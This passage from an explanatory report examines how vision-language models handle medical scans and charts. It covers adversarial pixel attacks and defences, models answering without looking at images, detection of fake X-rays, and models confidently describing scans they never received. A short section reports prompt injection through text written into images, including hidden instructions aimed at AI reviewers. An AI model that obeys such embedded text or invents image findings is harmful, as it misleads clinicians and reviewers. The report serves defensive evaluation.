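The simplest defence is to process an image slightly before the model receives it, to try to destroy the perturbation. How well this works depends on the attack. In tests by Jia and colleagues on six commercial models, the average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 80.3% after JPEG compression, and to 60.5% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood. Against the attack by Yuan and colleagues, JPEG compression barely helped, but a mild blur cut the success rate to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 3% on GPT-5.4.

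Cleaning an image can also destroy evidence. A three-by-three-pixel median filter erases any line one pixel wide, because such a line fills at most three of the nine pixels in a block, so thin gridlines and error bars would vanish. It may be better to ask the model the same question about the original and a cleaned copy, and have a person check the figure if the answers differ.

### Training on perturbed images

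Adversarial training builds the defence into the model. For each training image, the developer searches for the most harmful change within the budget, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the aim is to

choose θ to minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ)

where the maximum covers all changes δ within the budget. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* compares LLaVA-1.5 with three versions that have adversarially trained encoders, called SLADE, FARE and TeCoA. The third column shows accuracy under an attack that limits the change to each pixel value to 4/255. The fourth shows an attack that limits the overall size of the change, so some values can change more than others.

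| Encoder | No attack | Limit on each value | Limit on overall size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1% | 42.8% | 53.9% |
| SLADE | 63.1% | 53.9% | 50.9% |
| FARE | 56.0% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| TeCoA | 52.1% | 50.7% | 50.0% |

All three helped against the first attack, but FARE and TeCoA lost accuracy on untouched photographs. Under the second attack, the original encoder did better than all three, so a model that resists one kind of small change may have no advantage against another.

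In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) adapted Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, using nearly 89,000 image–question pairs from eight types of medical imaging, with a fifth held back for testing. The model was trained first on worked answers, then with rewards from a second model for sound clinical reasoning. Both stages included perturbed inputs.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | No attack | Under attack |
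|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Ordinary medical training | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| SafeMed-R1 | 91.47% | 84.45% |

Ordinary medical training made the model much more accurate on untouched images but also much easier to attack. A hospital that chose by normal test score would have picked the model that was easiest to attack of the three. The model without medical training scored a whole percentage on each type of scan, which suggests a smaller test sample, but a smaller sample wouldn't explain so large a gap.

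SafeMed-R1 scores 2.8 points lower on untouched images but 59.3 points higher on attacked ones. By these figures, it would give more correct answers overall only if attackers perturbed more than about 4.5% of the images. A hospital might prefer it even below that rate, since a deliberate misdiagnosis could do more harm than an ordinary error.

The 84.45% figure applies to one kind of attack on the image. Pramana and colleagues did not test attacks through text or attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. They state a limit for the changes used in training, but it applies to the model's internal representation of the input. The paper gives no limit on pixel changes for the test, so readers cannot tell how many grey levels of change the model withstood.

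### A guarantee for small changes

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack will fail. Randomized smoothing does offer one, within a limited range. The system adds random noise to the image many times, asks the model the same question each time, and returns the most common answer. Pramana and colleagues include this step in their design and restate a formula from a 2019 paper by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter:

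R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer and pB is that of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on the standard bell curve. No change with an overall size below R can alter the most common answer. The overall size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A change of size R spread evenly over 150,528 values alters each by 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.42 of a grey level. An attack that changes every value by 4 grey levels has an overall size of about 6.1, nearly ten times R. Turning a single white pixel black has a size of 1.7, so the guarantee does not cover that change either.

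Stronger noise raises R only if the model keeps giving the same answer. At σ = 0.5, the noise's standard deviation is half the distance from black to white, and a faint fracture or a thin error bar could disappear in it. The system also has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs. Even if 100 runs all agree, R is only about 0.75 at σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence. Pramana and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to evaluate at realistic scale for large models, and they report no guarantees for SafeMed-R1.

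The guarantee also does not cover whether the answer is right. If the trial's chart has a truncated axis and a model calls the drug's effect large in 90 of every 100 noisy runs, smoothing can certify "large", but this means only that tiny changes to the misleading chart would not alter the misleading answer. Redrawing the bars on a full axis would change thousands of pixels, putting the corrected chart far outside R. Adversarial training has the same limitation, since it teaches a model to ignore small changes to pixels but not how to read a badly chosen axis.

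### Would an attacker bother?

Computing power is a minor obstacle. Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs in three hours on four high-end graphics processors. A bigger obstacle is that an attacker may not know which model will receive the image, what the user will ask or how the software will process the file first.

Simpler deceptions avoid much of that uncertainty. A truncated axis needs no special software, survives compression and misleads human readers too. Someone who can tamper with a hospital scan on its way to the model could also replace it with another patient's. For most charts and business documents, misleading design and false text are probably a greater risk than changes too small to see.

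Perturbation's one advantage over these methods is that a person who checks the picture will see nothing false in it. That could matter where software makes the first decision and people look only at a sample, as with automatically approved insurance claims or figures sent to an AI reviewer. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each image has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, submitting 20 images gives a 64% chance that at least one succeeds.

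Testing is most clearly justified for open medical models, because an attacker can get white-box access to them and even small perturbations have done harm. Yuan and colleagues conclude more broadly from their results that models of this kind should not be the only check on a safety-critical decision.

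## Do models use the picture or the words around it?

Attacking the scans did little to hurt models' performance on the medical test whose questions included detailed written cases, because the models could answer about as well without the images. A right answer about a figure is therefore weak evidence that the model used the figure, unless someone has checked how the model answers without it.

### How words can supply the answer

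The wording of a question often reveals part of the answer. Asking what type of fracture an X-ray shows implies that there is a fracture, and asking how far a drug lowered blood pressure implies that the line on the chart goes down. Answer options narrow the choice further. A caption or clinical history may state the finding outright, and a model may have memorized a well-known chart during training. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) found early evidence that medical models rely more on such text than on the image.

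Ordinary training does little to discourage this, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability, however it got there. If A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, the most that looking at the image can improve the average training score is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The information an image adds is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, minus the uncertainty that remains once the image is also known. Suppose the image always settles a yes/no question. If the answers split evenly, the image adds 1 bit per question. If 90% of the answers are yes, it adds only 0.47 bits, because a model that ignores the image and always answers yes is already right 90% of the time.

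Training sets also rarely contain questions with a missing or mismatched image, so models get little practice in declining to answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B initially answered 45% of questions about blank or wrong images as if the image were the right one. After Ahmed and colleagues trained it further on correctly matched images only, the share rose to 96%.

### Rerunning a test without the images

The basic control is to ask every question again with the image removed. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 65% without them. The images add 15 points. The other 65 points, 81% of the score, aren't evidence that the model used the images, because it can score that much without them. It may still have used them, even on questions it could have answered from the words alone. The 15-point gain is a net figure, since the model may get some questions right only when the image is removed.

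*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. They kept 60 to 99% on individual benchmarks, with the medical ones near the top of that range. Lucky guesses account for some of this. One of the medical benchmarks has only yes/no questions, so random guessing would, on average, keep at least half of a model's normal accuracy.

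The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Its counts don't fully support that. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32.1%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them, so the gain of 36.7 points was larger than the score without images. The counts come from a later part of the study, so different settings may explain the conflict.

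A benchmark can also contain patterns that no person would notice. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model never saw an X-ray, its score shows how predictable the benchmark's answers are from text alone.

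How much the images matter depends heavily on the material. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without images. The table gives average accuracy.

| Questions about | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 12% | 89% |
| Infographics | 34% | 88% |
| Chest X-rays (VQA-RAD) | 31% | 67% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% |
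| Microscopy | 57% | 60% |
| Expert-level medical cases | 41% | 43% |

Infographics are the closest of these to charts, and most of the models' accuracy on them depends on the image. The tiny gain from images on expert medical cases is probably an underestimate. Asadi and colleagues measured scores of 65.5 to 77.8% on that benchmark with images, and Ahmed's team capped the length of answers, which cut off some long ones. GPT-5.5 also returned nothing for most questions without an image, so the averages come mainly from the other four models.

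One proposed remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three models and removed 74 to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. But three models guessing at random among five options would remove 49%. The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because all three models got them wrong from the text alone. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filtered set is useful for ranking those three models, but its scores don't measure how well they interpret images.

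### Diagnoses of images that were never sent

Asadi and colleagues use the word "mirage" for an answer that confidently describes an image the model never received. To measure how often this happens, they wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them as plain text. An answer counted as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most models.

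The models invented detailed findings. GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a missing chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro reported an acute stroke on a missing brain scan. When asked what tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle. Read alone, these answers and the reasoning that comes with them look just like those given for real images.

The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a skin photograph, heart tracing, brain MRI, chest X-ray and pathology slide, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but replies naming a disease outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so this test best matches a case where software tells the model that a file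 is attached but then loses the file. In ordinary chat products, models reported a missing image more often, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

Some later models decline to answer more often, at least when a question plainly depends on the picture. The five models in Ahmed's comparison gave substantive answers to 39% of questions about missing documents, but to 86% of questions about missing microscope images.

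### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

A model that declines to answer when an image is missing may still not rely on the image when it has one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in Gemma 4 26B. The model refused to say whether a finding was present when it received no X-ray. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite result, it kept almost half of its previously correct answers, which were now wrong.

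For each question, they tried two replacement pictures, one with the opposite result for the finding in question and one with the same result. A model that reads the finding should change its answer with the first replacement and keep it with the second. The difference in how often answers change between the two cases shows how far they follow the finding rather than the change of picture.

| Model | Changed, opposite result | Changed, same result | Difference, points |
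|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The first difference is slightly off because the two swaps cover different cases. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often whether or not the finding changed, and LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. A text-only version of MedGemma, which received only the questions, scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, higher than both models. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

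The researchers also blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. The top three models in the table then changed only 18 to 34% of their correct answers. Some X-rays had a second marked area that stayed visible, but on those with just one, the models still changed only 13 to 38% of their correct answers. The models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked area, so a confidence score would not help a user identify those answers.

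Mix-ups between images of the same kind are the hardest to catch. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if nothing were wrong for 74% of blank images, 38% of wrong images of the same kind and 24% of wrong images of a different kind. Ahmed and colleagues trained it to decline in all three situations, which cut the rates to 0.4%, 24% and 3.5%. The trained model also refused 15% of valid images, up from 3%. An automatic judge produced these rates, and a check against human labels suggests that it overcounts answers given as if nothing were wrong.

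### Six fingers and one kidney

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of unusual but real anatomy. The models answered the same simple questions about both sets, such as how many fingers or kidneys are visible. A model that ignored the images and always gave the textbook answer would score 100% on the typical set and zero on the unusual one. The models averaged 71% on the typical set and 28% on the unusual one.

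| | Typical anatomy, correct | Rare anatomy, correct | Rare anatomy, textbook answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0% | 18.0% | 76.0% |

The models answered "five" in 74% of cases where a hand had extra fingers, and reported two kidneys in 96% of cases where a patient's kidneys had fused into one. A hospital that tested only typical anatomy would prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to GPT-5, even though Flash Lite was much worse at noticing unusual anatomy.

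Larger models in the Qwen3-VL family did no better on rare anatomy than smaller ones, and longer reasoning made little difference. Telling models that the image might show a rare case raised the scores of seven of the eight models by 4 to 14 points and lowered the score of the eighth. When Mayer and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer, the models chose it for only 2.5% of the rare images.

A specific hint had a far larger effect. The researchers told the models that an image probably showed unusual anatomy, gave them an unusual answer, and asked them to reject it only if they saw direct evidence against it. When the hint was true, GPT-5's accuracy on rare anatomy rose from 44% to 95%. When it was false, accuracy on typical anatomy fell from 80% to 42%. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose and fell by only about 10 points. A mistaken referral note could plausibly have a similar effect, although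 the study didn't test one.

These results show a strong bias towards typical answers, but the words around the picture may not be the only cause. When asked to draw a box around each finger, kidney or other item, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes on only 10% of the rare images. Mayer and colleagues also found signs that image encoders represent rare and typical anatomy quite similarly. A model that gets little information from the picture has to rely mostly on expectation.

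A model can also score well on rare cases without relying on the image. On 70 of the images, the team asked for a clinical decision, such as whether to refer a pregnant woman for genetic counselling. GPT-5 was right for 89% of the rare cases and only 23% of the typical ones, apparently because it tended to choose the cautious option, which was correct for rare anatomy.

The benchmark has only 34 different questions, and the comparison includes no flagship model from 2026. Models that can crop and enlarge a scan may do considerably better.

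### Titles and labels that contradict the data

With charts, the conflict is often between printed words and plotted marks. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) describes a launch presentation in which a bar labelled 69.1% was as tall as one labelled 30.8% and shorter than one labelled 52.8%. Someone who compares the bars will rank the results differently from someone who reads the labels, and people can notice the mismatch only if they look at both.

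Models do relatively well when they can rely on text. Of the types of misleading chart that Tonglet and colleagues tested, older models did best on those with misleading annotations, though they answered only 50.5% of those questions correctly. A model that relies on text can answer correctly when a bar is wrong, but it errs when the text is wrong, as most of Li's agents did when the dashboard title led them to the wrong choice.

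When a chart's printed label contradicts its plotted point, the image alone can't show which is correct. If a blood-pressure chart prints "144" beside a point drawn at 148, an editor needs to see the data table to find out which value is right. The most useful answer from a checker is that the label and the point disagree, but most chart benchmarks give credit only for a number.

Words around a well-constructed chart can also mislead people, as in many of the COVID-19 posts on Twitter. An editor who wants an independent reading should therefore first give the model the chart without the authors' caption, then compare the model's reading with the caption.

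### Instructions written into an image

A model can also treat text in an image as a command. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) warn in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* that radiology systems become vulnerable if they don't treat this text as untrusted input. Authors who hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers exploit the same weakness.

Some medical results indicate how much false text can matter, but none measures how often a written command reverses a diagnosis. Adding misleading text to the pixel changes made Ghosh and colleagues' attack considerably more effective. Mayer's false hints roughly halved GPT-5's accuracy, but they came from the user, and a model has more reason to rely on the user than on stray text on a scan.

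As with pixel perturbations, a hospital could compare the model's answers on the original scan and on a copy with the text covered. Removing all text from the scan would be a crude defence, because markings such as "L" for the left side can matter to the diagnosis.

### Controls for one figure and for a test set

A user with a single figure can do several things in a few minutes:

- Ask for a detail that appears only in the picture, such as the colour of the placebo line, and check the answer by eye. This helps to catch a failed upload.
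- Ask the original question in a new conversation without the figure. If the answer is the same, it is no evidence that the model used the picture.
- Crop out the title and leave out the caption or clinical history. If the verdict changes, it depended on the words.
- Swap in a similar figure with a different correct answer. For a chart, this can be a copy with the drug and placebo values exchanged.

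None of these tests is conclusive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison with and without an image as only a proxy, because an answer given with the image present doesn't show whether the model got it from the image. Swapping the image can also mislead. Gemma 4 26B changed 54% of its correct answers when the finding changed and 22% when it stayed the same, so a single changed answer could easily be chance. Repeating each question a few times helps separate a real effect from ordinary variation.

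A user can also tell the model to decline if the image doesn't support the question. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, such an instruction cut unsupported answers from 45% to 7%, but the model then refused 38% of valid images, up from 2%. Users need a test set with known answers to judge whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, to measure how much of a score remains without images, and to see how a model handles rare cases. The set also needs examples with and without the finding. On 452 X-rays that all showed the finding in question, the text-only MedGemma scored 91.8%, and a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

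## Can altered or generated medical scans be detected?

A diagnostic model can use a scan correctly and still be wrong if someone has altered or generated the scan. Unlike pixel perturbations, these fakes can mislead doctors as well as software.

Radiologists recognise generated X-rays more often than chance, but they miss many of them. Dedicated detectors can catch more than 90% of fakes, even from a generator they were not trained on. However, the same detector may label most genuine scans from an unfamiliar hospital as fake.

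### Tumours added and removed

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used a generative model to add lung tumours to CT scans and to remove them. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. The team had added tumours to 30 of the scans, removed all tumours from another 30, and left 20 unaltered. They also gave the scans to a cancer-screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017.

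| Reader | Found cancer where tumours were added | Found no cancer where tumours were removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist 2 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist 3 | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Screening model | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The four readers made only one error between them on the untouched scans, so poor diagnostic skill can't explain these results. The paper reports average success rates of 99.2% for additions and 95.8% for removals. The counts in the table match the first figure but give 89% for removals.

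After learning about the tampering, the radiologists examined 20 more scans. Additions now fooled them 70% of the time and removals 90%. These figures are rough because the second trial had only five scans of each kind. The radiologists also raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers.

Removing a tumour from a scan is arguably more dangerous than adding one, because a patient whose scan looks healthy may not get a second scan. The radiologists said that every patient with an added tumour needed follow-up, and a later, untouched scan could expose the fake.

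### What 17 radiologists noticed

Specialists also had trouble identifying X-rays generated from scratch. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* (2022), 15 Finnish radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons distinguished real knee X-rays from generated ones with an average accuracy of 61%. Making those images required a specially trained model, but by 2025 anyone could ask ChatGPT to generate an X-ray.

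Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues tested how convincing such images are in *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, published in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints the abstract. The study used 264 X-rays, half of them real, in two sets:

- 77 images of various body parts generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 77 real ones
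- 55 chest X-rays generated by RoentGen, an open model built for that purpose, and 55 real ones

Seventeen radiologists from six countries first saw the GPT-4o set without knowing the purpose of the study. They rated each image's quality and gave a diagnosis. When the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said some of the images were AI-generated.

Later accounts sometimes misreport this figure. Chingarande (2026), in *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, writes that the radiologists identified 41% of the synthetic images, and also describes all 264 images as synthetic. The 41% is a share of the radiologists, not of the images. A radiologist who noticed one odd X-ray could count the same as one who noticed dozens, so the figure does not show how many fakes went unnoticed.

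Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they classified 75% of the GPT-4o set correctly on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. On the RoentGen set, they averaged 70%. They would have scored about 50% on either set by guessing. The earlier 41% figure and the 75% figure measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much a warning helps.

The researchers gave the same task to four multimodal models. On the GPT-4o set, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. No model caught every fake in either set. Both OpenAI models did better than the average radiologist, but the fakes came from an OpenAI model, which may have given them an advantage. The result is therefore weak evidence that they would recognise fakes made with other companies' models.

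RSNA's press release, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), differs slightly from the abstract of the paper, which RSNA also published. It gives the lowest model score as 57%. It also says that individual radiologists scored between 62% and 78% on the RoentGen set, but in the abstract those figures are the confidence interval for the average, so the release probably mislabels them.

Years of experience, which ranged from 0 to 40, made no difference to how well the radiologists did. Specialists in bones and joints did better than the others.

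### Editing a real X-ray

Newer image models can also start from a real X-ray. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) compared two ways of making a fake. In the text-only method, the model received a patient's age, sex and findings from a real radiology report. In the image-conditioned method, it also received a normal X-ray from someone of the same sex and similar age, and added the disease to it.

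The researchers made 1,280 fake X-rays with OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview and mixed them with 320 real ones from diseased patients. Four radiologists judged each image on its own. The table shows the share of fakes they caught.

| Image model | Text only | Image-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 63.5% | 37.8% |
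| Both | 56.1% | 34.0% |

When a model makes a fake from a real X-ray, the original provides realistic anatomy, noise and contrast, so the model only has to add signs of disease. The radiologists also agreed with each other less about these fakes, which suggests that a second opinion would often conflict with the first.

Overall, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 45.0% and a specificity of 92.4%. The average of the two is 68.7%, close to the 70% and 75% in Tordjman's study, where half of the images were fake. Wang's readers were more reluctant to call an image fake, even though 80% of the images were. (They did not know the proportion.)

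If 10 of a hospital's 10,000 X-rays were image-conditioned fakes, readers with these error rates would catch about three of them and wrongly flag about 760 real ones.

Radiologists did better when they could compare a fake with a real X-ray. The researchers showed each image-conditioned fake that a radiologist had missed to the same person again, beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79% of the time for gpt-image-2 and 84% for the Google model; guessing would have given 50%. This shows that the fakes contained visible flaws. But the radiologists knew that exactly one image in each pair was fake, and they wouldn't have that information when reading an ordinary X-ray.

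### Signs that an image is too perfect

According to RSNA, bones in generated X-rays are often too smooth, spines too straight, lungs too symmetrical and blood vessels too uniform. Fractures tend to be clean and may cross only one side of the bone. The abstract also lists even grain across the image and slightly unnatural soft tissue.

These signs come from images made by GPT-4o and RoentGen, and there is good reason to doubt they will last. An image-conditioned fake inherits a real person's crooked spine and uneven lungs, so a reader looking for excessive symmetry may find none. Flaws also depend on the disease. Wang's radiologists caught 55% of the fakes showing a collapsed lung but only 39% of those showing pneumonia, possibly because the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung is hard to draw convincingly. The study did not record which clues they used.

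Mismatches with the surrounding tissue are no longer a reliable sign that a tumour is fake. Mirsky's team showed one radiologist ten scans in which a program had simply pasted in another patient's tumour. The radiologist rejected all ten, along with three of ten real scans. Pasted tumours cut across airways and had noise that didn't match the surrounding tissue. The generative model avoided these faults by fitting each tumour to the anatomy around it.

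A tidy X-ray can be genuine, since some people have straight spines. Visible signs of alteration or generation are a good reason to request the original file, but their absence is only weak evidence that an image is real.

### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

A dedicated detector is a program trained only to separate real images from fakes. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) presents one that did better than human experts on a collection covering twelve generators and six types of scan. Because new generators appear all the time, detectors also need a harder test, on images from generators that were absent from their training.

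Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CTForensics*, trained a detector of generated CT scans on 23,000 real slices and 23,000 made by one generator. They then tested it on images from ten generators, nine of which were not used in training. Mean accuracy was 96.0%. Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, was 99.96%. The detector therefore ranked the images almost perfectly, and most of its errors probably came from a cut-off score that did not suit every generator.

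All the real slices in that test came from the same collection as those used in training. The detector might do worse on real scans from elsewhere, and part of its success could come from recognising the collection.

In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on real chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and fakes from one generator. They set the cut-off to flag about 5% of real NIH images. The table shows how the detector did on fakes from a different generator and on real X-rays.

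| Test images | Fakes flagged | Real X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NIH X-rays and fakes, standard processing | 93.5% | 4.8% |
| The same kinds of image after JPEG compression, original cut-off | 98.7% | 82.0% |
| The same compressed images, new cut-off | 48.6% | 6.5% |
| Real X-rays from another collection, Open-I | – | 59.4% |

JPEG compression raised the detector's scores for both real and fake images, so the detector flagged nearly every image at the original cut-off. A new cut-off removed most of the false alarms, but the detector then missed half of the fakes because compression had also made real and fake images harder to tell apart. Training on processed copies of the images recovered part of the loss. Across 13 kinds of processing, it raised the detection rate for unfamiliar fakes by an average of 15 percentage points and slightly reduced false alarms.

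The Open-I result is more worrying because that collection contains no fakes. Collections differ in brightness, contrast and processing, and a detector can score well partly by learning what one collection looks like. A program that used only six simple pixel statistics detected 56% of the unfamiliar fakes. A second detector, built on the image encoder of the medical model MedGemma, detected almost as many fakes as the first and flagged only 15.9% of the Open-I images. That is much better, but still three times the intended rate.

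Shahriyar and colleagues also combined their first detector with an automatic check of image quality. Together, they rejected 29% of the real NIH X-rays and still accepted 3% of the unfamiliar fakes. The quality check alone passed 83% of standard X-rays but only 48% of X-rays taken from the front, which are often taken at the bedside with portable equipment. A research collection that used this check could have too few images of the sickest patients.

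### False alarms on real scans

Detecting a small edit is a different task from detecting a wholly generated image. For *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) assembled 90,000 brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. A third are real, a third have an added lesion, and a third have had one removed. Ten image-editing models made the changes. The team's detector marks a suspicious region, explains what is wrong with it, and then gives a verdict.

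Chen and Feng (2026) report in *MedForge-RSI* that the detector was 99.2% accurate on familiar material but did far worse in their own tests. Those tests used 2,000 clean images and 2,000 with distortions that imitated resizing, printing and rescanning, and photographing a screen.

They then tried to improve the detector without retraining it. In each of 20 rounds, it reviewed its errors on 40 labelled images, wrote notes for itself and built small image-analysis tools. The system kept only the changes that passed a check on separate images. The table shows the results for the version with the best final scores. The sensitivities before the changes follow from the reported accuracy and specificity, because half the images were real.

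| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images: accuracy | 76.5% | 87.9% |
| Clean images: specificity | 53.8% | 89.3% |
| Clean images: sensitivity | 99.2% | 86.4% |
| Distorted images: accuracy | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| Distorted images: specificity | 22.1% | 58.8% |
| Distorted images: sensitivity | 95.9% | 82.2% |

The original detector caught nearly every fake but also flagged almost half of the clean real scans and more than three quarters of the distorted real scans as fake. The improved version wrongly flagged far fewer real scans but missed more fakes. It still flagged 41% of distorted real scans, which is too many for an insurer that receives photographs of printed X-rays. The method also needs images already known to be real or fake, which a hospital may not have.

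Chen and Feng report that a detector's score fell to 77% on a test set with generators it had not seen in training. The unfamiliar fakes explain little of this drop, because the same detector scored only 79.5% on a comparable set with familiar generators. Most of the errors in both sets were probably real scans misclassified as fake.

The 99.2% figure also deserves some caution. If a third of the test images were real, at most 2.4% of them could have been wrongly rejected at that score. Chen and Feng attribute the difference to test conditions closer to real use, but they drew their clean images from the same held-out pool as the original test.

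Shahriyar's team independently found a similar problem. When they tested the MedForge detector on 300 real NIH X-rays, it labeled 59% of them fake. It also labeled 42% of the fakes from one generator and 17% from another as real, though its developers had trained it to find local edits, not wholly generated images.

Commercial claims need the same scrutiny. AI or Not (2026), which sells detection software, reports that its product caught every fake in the image set that Tordjman's team released and was 95% accurate overall, so all its errors must have been real X-rays that it called fake. Anyone considering a detector should first run it on their own genuine scans, in their usual file format, and count how many it flags as fake.

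### Edited scans that expose a model's shortcuts

Adding a disease to a real X-ray also has a legitimate use in testing diagnostic models. If the original and altered X-rays differ only in the added disease, a model should change its prediction for that disease and keep its other predictions roughly the same.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) combined RoentGen with an existing image editor to build a tool that adds requested findings to X-rays. Radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of cases. The tool was less reliable with emphysema and small lung nodules, so the researchers left those out of later tests.

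They then gave four diagnostic models normal X-rays and edited copies. All four raised their predictions for diseases the tool had not been asked to add. Adding a lung mass led even the least affected model, Ark+, to raise its estimates for every other disease tested. The models seem to have partly learned to recognize that a patient looks ill and to use that as a shortcut to each diagnosis. An ordinary accuracy score can hide this because sick patients often have several diseases at once.

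The edits sometimes changed more than the intended disease, which weakens some of the results. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the edited images for most other diseases, and in 92% for fluid in the lungs. A model that reported an enlarged heart in these images may have been correct. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that editing may leave changes too subtle for a person to see, and a model might react to those instead of the disease. The evidence is stronger where a model predicted something that radiologists rarely saw in the edited images, such as a hernia.

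Adding edited X-rays to the training data reduced the problem. Performance was measured as the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it. On held-out NIH images, this chance rose from 77% with a model trained only on real NIH images to 90% with the new model for fluid in the lungs, and from 82% to 92% for hernia. The new model had a milder fault in the opposite direction. Each edited X-ray contained only one added disease, and the model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

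### Demonstrated ability and documented harm

These experiments show that people can make scans that deceive radiologists and software, but none documents a patient harmed or an insurer defrauded by a fake scan. Tordjman warns of invented fractures in lawsuits and of hackers planting images in hospital records, but the study tested neither. Wang and colleagues say that fake scans could be used for insurance and disability fraud, but that they did not evaluate this.

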